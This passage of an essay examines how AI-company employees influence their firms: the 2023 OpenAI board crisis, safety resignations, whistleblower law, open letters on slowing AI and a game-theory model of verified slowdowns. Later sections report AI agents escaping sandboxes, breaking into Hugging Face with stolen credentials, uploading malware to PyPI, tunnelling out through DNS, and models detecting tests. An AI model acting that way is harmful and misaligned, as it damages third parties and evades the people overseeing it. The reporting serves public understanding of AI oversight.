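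The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, and found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. They concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Nadella suspected jealousy or poor communication, and called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city".

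WilmerHale's findings deserve weight because it interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI released only a summary, which came from a board that had already taken Altman back. The finding about safety is also narrower than it sounds. The directors may not have feared any particular product, but they could hardly oversee safety if the chief executive gave them false information about it. Still, nothing suggests that they dismissed Altman to slow OpenAI down. Shear, their second interim chief executive, might have slowed the company, since he had said publicly that he wanted AI progress to slow significantly.

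### What made the threat credible

The labour-market example, in which a company replaces about a third of the people who leave, assumes that a small share of workers leave one by one. If 747 of 770 people had left at once, OpenAI would have had 23 employees left and hardly anyone to teach new recruits how its models worked.

Microsoft's offer made this a realistic prospect. *Microsoft swallows OpenAI's core team*, published by the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, estimated that founding a start-up would have delayed Altman's group by more than a year, which is consistent with the roughly 15 months Anthropic took to train its first Claude. Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the mission,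 according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

In his deposition, Nadella put Microsoft's cost of absorbing OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion, including compensation for the OpenAI equity they would lose. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion at the trial. These totals come to between $32 million and $38 million per employee, more than 100 times the $300,000 salary used in the Maven calculation. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He said he wanted to keep the staff from starting another company or being recruited by competitors, which would have hurt both OpenAI and Microsoft.

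Other investors also wanted Altman back. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, some considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, which would have made it harder for the company to raise money. The directors therefore had no large sum to offer as retention bonuses, and the people who might have provided one supported Altman's return.

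The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but the staff knew how to build the models and Microsoft supplied the computers. OpenAI's founders had put a non-profit in charge so that the non-profit's mission would come before investors' returns. The independent directors held no equity, which left them free to put the mission first, but almost everyone they depended on stood to lose money from their decision.

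The directors might still have won more people over. WilmerHale found that they acted quickly, without warning important partners or conducting a full inquiry. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, or the executive team would quit. Shear also threatened to resign unless they produced evidence. The directors had Sutskever's report, and Murati had shared some of their doubts about Altman, so a fuller explanation on the first day might have divided the staff, but it was probably too late once nearly everyone had signed the letter.

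### Why the staff signed

Many employees were about to become rich. Investors had offered to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was due to close at the start of December. Fortune (2023) judged the sale "as good as dead" without Altman. According to Business Insider's interviews, as reported in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, one employee said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars in equity were at stake, and a former employee called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff".

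Money helps explain both why the first people signed and why so many others followed. In *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor observed that each new signature made OpenAI equity look less valuable, which gave the next person a stronger reason to sign. Suppose an employee's stake would be worth $1 million if OpenAI survived and nothing if it collapsed, and the employee valued Microsoft's promise to match it at $700,000. Staying is the better choice only if the company has more than a 70% chance of surviving, which it probably does if 20 people are leaving but not if 700 are. A small group can therefore fall apart in the way Turner feared, while a large enough one keeps growing.

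Signing also required much less sacrifice than leaving. The signatories said only that they "may" resign, and if the board gave in they would keep their jobs and their shares. Some probably never intended to go. But the directors couldn't know how many, and they risked losing the company if they guessed wrong.

Some people felt pressure from colleagues to sign the letter, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who did not sign, has said. He agreed that the board should resign but objected to details of the letter. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz notes that a large share of the people who didn't sign had left within about six months. He thinks they may have felt unwelcome or come to see their work as harmful. If the company punished non-signers, he thinks, many others had probably signed to protect themselves. The departures alone don't show which explanation is right, because people who disagreed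 with the company's direction were more likely both to refuse to sign and to leave.

Staff had reasons besides money and pressure for threatening to leave. Altman was popular with many of them, and the board had given them almost no reason for dismissing him. They could also sincerely believe that its decision would destroy OpenAI. Even Murati, who had serious concerns about Altman's leadership, said in June 2026 that the company would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring him back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Sutskever gave a similar reason for changing his mind. Both had taken part in the crisis and had an interest in defending their actions, but their fear was reasonable when 97% of the staff were threatening to leave.

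The Amodei group's departure may also have left fewer critics of Altman inside OpenAI, which would fit Hirschman's argument about exit and voice. This can explain only a little of the vote, because the group was small and most of the 770 employees joined after it left. Many of them received equity as part of their pay.

The same kind of threat would be much harder to use to slow AI development. Microsoft was willing to spend $25 billion because the staff would keep building models it could sell. A group that wanted to build more slowly would be worth less to such an employer, and its members would risk their own shares. The Amodei group found investors who cared about safety, but the first $124 million from them was about half a percent of what Microsoft was ready to spend.

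### The five questions

| Question | Departures of 2020 | Threat of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What did they demand? | Nothing public from OpenAI; they wanted their own company | The board's resignation and the return of Altman and Brockman |
| What changed? | A second frontier developer, with its own safety policies | Altman and Brockman returned; three of the four directors left the board |
| Would it have changed anyway? | Safety policies and chatbots probably, but later | Probably not within days |
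| Did the work move elsewhere? | It continued at OpenAI and also grew at Anthropic | No; the threat was enough |
| How long did the change last? | Anthropic is still independent | Altman was still chief executive three years later |

Without either Microsoft's offer or the staff letter, the board probably would not have given way in 2023, because it had already withstood weaker pressure. Brockman, Pachocki and others resigned on Friday, and investors pressed for Altman's return all weekend, but on Sunday the directors appointed Shear instead. They gave way only after the offer and the letter, which came within hours of each other. It is therefore impossible to say how either would have worked alone, though Toner's testimony suggests that the directors took the letter much more seriously because of the offer.

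Altman kept his position, but the unity that restored him to it was short-lived. "We didn't lose a single employee," he told staff in a message that OpenAI published after his return. He rejoined the board in March 2024. Sutskever left that May, around the same time as several safety researchers, and Murati announced her departure in September. By then OpenAI had at least 3,500 employees, up from about 750 at the time of the crisis, according to an analysis of LinkedIn profiles reported by Fortune (2024). Most of its staff had therefore joined too late to sign the letter.

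## Researchers who resigned and warned the public

A researcher who resigns alone cannot threaten a company as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, because a frontier developer can usually replace one person. But that researcher has seen the work from inside and can tell outsiders about it. The effect depends on whether the warning contains anything new and whether people believe it and act on it.

### Two departures from Google

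Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. In late 2020 managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. In December Google told her it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google later changed how it reviewed research and handled some departures, but it also dismissed Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and kept building language models. The paper came out in March 2021, and the dispute probably brought it far more readers.

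Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023, aged 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. He had no misconduct to expose, and people listened because of his standing in the field. He would have had that standing as a Google employee too, but after leaving he could speak without anyone wondering whose interests he was serving.

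### OpenAI's safety researchers in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find within four years a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by that month. Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned within hours. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

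Sutskever praised OpenAI as he left, then founded a start-up, Safe Superintelligence. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His warning was useful because it concerned a specific public promise that journalists could check. Fortune soon reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised 20% of compute. OpenAI responded by creating a board safety committee that included Altman, but it did not restore the team. Leike joined Anthropic to continue the same research.

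Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. He refused, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

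On 17 May Kelsey Piper of Vox made the terms public. The promise lasted for life, and departing staff were not allowed to reveal that they had made it. If they refused to sign, OpenAI could cancel their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. In a second article, Piper published documents showing that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign. The company could also exclude former staff from the share sales it organised, which were almost the only way to sell shares in a private company.

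Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause allowing it, and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Vox found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI this power. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested equity and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

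The release has the clearest link to a resignation of any change at OpenAI that spring. It came six days after the first article and covered the exact terms Kokotajlo had rejected. OpenAI probably would not have given up those terms soon without the publicity, because the secrecy clause kept them hidden and stopped everyone who signed from warning the next person to leave. But the concession only let former staff keep what they had already earned, and OpenAI lost nothing except a means of keeping them quiet. Addressing Leike's complaint about compute would have been much more expensive, and OpenAI responded to it with a committee.

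### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have information about risks that they need not share with governments, and that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal. Seven signatories had left OpenAI, and the four who still worked there all signed anonymously.

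They made four requests, and companies and legislators have mostly adopted the parts that keep concerns inside the company or take them to officials:

| Request | What companies did | What California law requires |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements against criticising a company over AI risks, and no loss of equity for doing so | OpenAI released most former staff; Anthropic renounced such terms in its safety policy of October 2024; Google was still looking to amend DeepMind's older contracts in December 2026 | Contracts may not stop safety staff from making protected reports |
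| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline; Anthropic set up anonymous reporting of breaches of its safety policy | Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel |
| A culture of open criticism, including in public, with trade secrets protected | Practice varies and depends on managers | Nothing specific |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | No comparable promise from OpenAI or Anthropic | Nothing specific |

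Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California law, SB 53, in September 2025. It imposes safety duties on developers and, since January 2026, has protected whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must send monthly updates to anyone who reports through their internal channel, and a worker who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

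SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or the public, so the right it grants is much narrower than the one the signatories wanted. It also excludes most of the people who train models, because assessing risk isn't their job. General employment law may protect them, but usually only if they report something unlawful.

These provisions also drew on an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which included whistleblower protections before the letter appeared. Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024. SB 53 began the following year as a bill mainly about whistleblowers and public computing, and legislators added most of the safety duties later. The OpenAI scandal gave them a vivid example of why staff needed protection, which may have helped the whistleblower provisions survive, though some version of them would probably have passed anyway.

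Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect workers who report AI security flaws or violations to regulators, Congress or their employer, and would stop companies from using contracts to remove that protection. The bill lapses in early January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first.

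### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

In February 2026, several more safety researchers responsible for guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within about a week of each other (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). These resignations got far less attention than Jacob Coxon's that September.

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved in May 2026 to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. On 8 September he resigned and said he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had but believed they had to win the race themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

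He thought that was too great a gamble for a private company to take on everyone's behalf. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine but believed that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, but wrote that preventing a global race might require a step as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

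Coxon asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He did not ask them to resign. In Hirschman's terms, he was recommending voice to them, although he had chosen exit himself.

Two of Coxon's senior colleagues responded almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he also said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He thought the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said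 researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards ...".

### Why people believed him

Very little of this was secret. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI, the typical researcher gave 10%, which is close to Hubinger's estimate. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

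Coxon was in a good position to rebut sceptics' long-held suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Anthropic's shares take six months to vest and he left after four, shortly before the company went public, so he gained nothing from a higher share price. He still owned some equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company too. Hubinger and Marks gave up nothing comparable, but they took a risk by contradicting the reassuring version of their employer's story while still working there.

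All of this is strong evidence that the warnings were sincere, but weaker evidence that they were correct. Coxon knew what his colleagues said in private and how the models behaved; he told Axios that models detecting when someone is testing them was now "just a daily fact". But training language models doesn't give anyone special insight into whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to the race, which was his main disagreement with Anthropic's leaders, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

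Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan was probably the most useful new information. Outsiders could have guessed it, but now the person responsible for the work had said so on the record. By contrast, the serving OpenAI staff who called for a right to warn in 2024 withheld their names. This may reflect a difference between the two companies as much as a change over time, though OpenAI staff had since begun speaking openly too. Hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

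### What the warning changed

Within ten days, Coxon's post had drawn more than 170 million views, and dozens of people in the industry had publicly supported him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing within days. According to a CNN report quoted on Slashdot, Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed to Amodei's proposal to embed independent watchdogs at AI companies.

Coxon deserves little of the credit for that. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter that month calling for tools to slow AI development, and OpenAI had paused some training in August.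 Executives were already under pressure to offer something, though Coxon's resignation may have affected when they did so and how many people were watching.

Coxon's influence on other researchers is easier to trace. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned and had planned to explain why at some point. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now.

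Coxon had asked for a coordinated slowdown or government intervention, but neither had happened two months later. In November the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). There is also no sign that losing one pretraining researcher delayed a model.

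### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

The three published a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said managers told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing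 safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". ABC News reported that the three also feared the way the company talked about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have good motives and still send an evaluator something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people who annoy it. Outsiders cannot tell how serious the breach was without seeing the investigation's findings or the messages. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect confidential material, but it could have said what kind of rule the three had broken without revealing what they had shared.

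The case also exposes a gap in the rules that followed the 2024 scandal. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not to METR, a private non-profit, even when the developer has invited it in. The "Right to Warn" signatories had asked for a channel to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, a description that fits METR. An employee who deals with outside evaluators has to rely on the employer's goodwill or argue that a more general law applies.

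### Leaving or staying

The usual objection to resigning over safety is Hirschman's, that exit removes an organisation's internal critics. Safety researchers who resign also withdraw work that worried outsiders want more of. The company loses a little speed when a pretraining researcher such as Coxon leaves, but loses some of its capacity to make models safe when someone like Leike does.

The best evidence for the objection that resignations remove safety advocates from inside a company comes from OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working there on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had left. The company had dissolved its superalignment team, and nobody as senior as Leike remained to demand the compute it had promised the team. But Leike himself had failed to get that compute, so it isn't obvious what he would have achieved by staying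 another year.

OpenAI still had critics on its staff after the departures. Korbak and Balesni were working at outside safety organisations in mid-2025, so they must have joined OpenAI after the exodus. People who care about safety leave AI companies, but others like them keep arriving, so the thought that "someone else will do it" is reassuring here. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's researchers were influential enough to annoy Washington. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) cites a source close to the administration who said they had "neutered" the company.

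Curi's article contains the best recent evidence for staying rather than resigning. Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI says its positions are based on what it sees in its own technology. Curi also reports that executives were adapting to a political backlash and had come to see some regulation as inevitable, so part of the shift would have happened without staff pressure. The cancelled donation is the most persuasive example of staff influence because it matches a specific complaint by researchers.

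Those researchers had leverage because there are so few of them, and pay for the most sought-after reaches hundreds of millions of dollars. Not everyone who worries about AI has that leverage, and the people OpenAI dismissed worked on safety. Many who left had first raised their concerns internally. In October, New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews from 虎嗅网, reports that most had known AI was dangerous when they joined, and that some joined for that reason. They had lost trust in the companies' leaders, who listened carefully, promised change and then did not act. Alex Turner had much the same experience at Google. Eight people who quit are a poor sample of those who tried to change things from inside, because anyone who succeeded had less reason to leave.

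One argument for leaving is that people outside a company can say and check things that employees cannot. The freedom to speak is easier to demonstrate. Kokotajlo went on to lead *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a race to superintelligence. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it, and Coxon later recommended it as being on track so far. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). However, Hubinger and Marks show that some employees can already speak very frankly. Leaving has a larger advantage at a company whose staff have reason to fear the consequences of speaking.

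Some former AI company employees have gone into independent auditing. Miles Brundage, a former senior policy adviser at OpenAI, founded the auditing institute AVERI. In September 2026 Josh Engels of Google DeepMind was also moving into independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026), and Benton was about to join METR. Benton argues that governments and companies won't find the will to restrain AI while only the companies can see the most advanced systems, since a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wants companies to disclose how fast capabilities are growing, report near misses and submit to independent assessment against minimum standards.

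METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack in August, and in November it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Both depended on the companies giving it access. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them rested on the removed evidence, which is more than an ordinary former employee bound by confidentiality could do. Readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust because they cannot see that evidence.

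Outside evaluators also need people inside who will talk to them. If Korbak's account is right, he lost his job for doing so. So Benton can do more at METR if some of his former colleagues stay at Anthropic, and they are in a stronger position if someone outside can confirm what they say. The evidence favours leaving when a researcher has a specific fact to disclose, as Kokotajlo had, or an evaluator to join. A safety researcher who has neither but still has some influence over what the company does probably gives up more than they gain by leaving.

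That influence may not last. Like the union organisers at DeepMind, staff at AI companies told CNN that they felt some urgency because automation will shrink their leverage. Automation would weaken warnings as well as threats to quit, because a company that needs fewer people to train its models will have fewer witnesses to how it trains them.

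## Open letters asking to slow AI

Six weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, more than 1,100 people at frontier companies signed a statement about the speed of AI development. Other groups had published three well-known appeals on the dangers of AI since 2023. Such letters can slow AI only if companies or governments act on them.

### The three earlier appeals

The four texts asked for very different things:

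| Date | What the signatories wanted | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell |
| May 2023 | For the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
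| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | More than 100,000 people, from Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry |
| July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI | Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies by mid-September |

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from new technology, organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. No leading company announced one, and no government imposed the moratorium that the signatories wanted if companies would not pause. Elon Musk signed while setting up his own AI company, xAI. In April, Altman criticised the letter for lacking technical detail and said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, though it had released GPT-4 only a month earlier. Epoch AI later estimated that the compute used to train leading models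 grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down "made little sense back then" because researchers could not have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

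The May 2023 statement, a single sentence from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, did not ask anyone to slow down, so company leaders could sign it without changing their plans. Later that year, President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest training runs, and more than two dozen governments acknowledged at a British summit that AI could cause catastrophic harm. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, so the two letters may have drawn attention to extreme risks without causing governments to act. Neither the order nor the summit limited training, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

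The Future of Life Institute also organised the call for a ban in October 2025. No government has adopted a ban, and no chief executive of a leading AI company signed the call.

### What the staff asked for in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement addressed to the US government (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The total reached 1,171 the next day.

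*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress. Governments and companies may therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for doing so.

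The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They set no deadline, named no level of capability at which slowing should start, and did not threaten to stop work. Some wanted to go further than the joint text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

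Google's employees had opposed their managers in the Maven letter, but many of the people who signed the July letter were managers. They included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over safety, signed as an Anthropic employee. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter.

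The companies' support made the letter harder for politicians to dismiss as the view of a few unhappy staff. It also makes the letter weak evidence of workers' bargaining power. The companies could endorse a request made to someone else without conceding anything, and they would benefit from a rule that also bound their competitors.

### Why companies say they cannot slow alone

Game theorists would describe the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two companies, A and B, each choose between slowing down and racing. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second, using made-up numbers in which higher is better:

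| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies would rather slow together than race together, because racing makes a serious accident more likely. But A gains a point by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race. Convincing A's managers that AI is dangerous may not change their decision, since these payoffs already include the danger.

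Verification can change the result. Suppose that outside inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a company that secretly races, and that its rival then starts racing too, soon enough to leave both with 2. Racing against a company that has slowed is now worth

4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p*.

This is less than the 3 points from slowing when *p* is more than one-half, so the inspectors don't have to be perfect.

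Each company still has to expect the other to slow. If the inspectors catch three out of four cheats, racing while the rival slows is worth 2.5, and slowing while the rival cheats is worth 1.75. Under these assumptions, company A does better by slowing if it thinks company B is more than one-third likely to slow too.

Common knowledge can raise that expectation. It means that A knows B is willing to slow, B knows that A knows, and so on. Schulman said he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Before July, OpenAI's managers might have guessed that Anthropic's would accept shared limits, but afterwards each group could see the other's names on the same request. Common knowledge would not help in the original table, where each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so signatures cannot replace inspectors.

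An agreement gets harder as the number of companies grows. If a company thinks each of five rivals has an independent 90% chance of complying, it should expect only a 59% chance that all five will. Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that a single major defector would leave the world facing almost as much risk. Companies would also have to agree on what to limit, such as capabilities, total compute or the share of compute that goes into developing new models. The science of checking compliance is still "nascent", and it is unclear what is technically possible.

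US antitrust law is another obstacle. It prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint limit on new models could look like such an agreement. Good intentions may not protect the companies, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was necessary for public safety. A company is free to slow down by itself, and shared safety standards are probably easier to defend than a shared cap. But Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. Leicht and Singer note that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

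### Security incidents and training pauses

The debate about the letter soon became a debate about OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. In August, Mowshowitz described in *The Pacing of the Frontier* how OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and had discovered this only after the attack. OpenAI paused some training that summer, though Associated Press reports differ on whether it did so in July or August.

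Anthropic also disclosed three cases in which its models had escaped the test environment, after reviewing more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Someone had misconfigured the network during tests with an outside partner. Claude models reached real servers and uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused training it considered non-essential.

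Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI had improved its security after the Hugging Face attack, but the upgrades were insufficient. On 20 September, one of its agents was searching for information inside a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off. The agent exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that matches web addresses to computers, to contact a public chatbot outside. 北京商报 reports that an automatic monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and reviewers received it three minutes later.

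On 25 September OpenAI stopped training and testing its newest models and abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened. ChatGPT stayed online. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), agents found access keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Others took public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being instructed to. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

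These pauses were real changes in conduct, unlike anything that followed the 2023 letters. But each followed a security failure, and rivals could keep working while OpenAI stopped. In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests that OpenAI's pauses did little to slow its main competitor.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, between the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's second pause. He wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months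 a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

By "pacing" he did not mean stopping. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would check that they had. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
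2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard compliance is to verify.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Stephanie Chan of Google, who signed the July letter, commented that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported having the ability to slow down even before the letter.

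The two governments whose cooperation mattered most rejected the idea. Leicht and Singer report that China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", though they think China may change its position if its own companies see similar dangers. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, later in September and agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But according to Condon, he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there.

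### Which promises the companies have kept

Anthropic has started on the first step. On 15 October it announced that a team from METR had begun getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The company wants evaluators who own none of its shares and don't depend on it financially.

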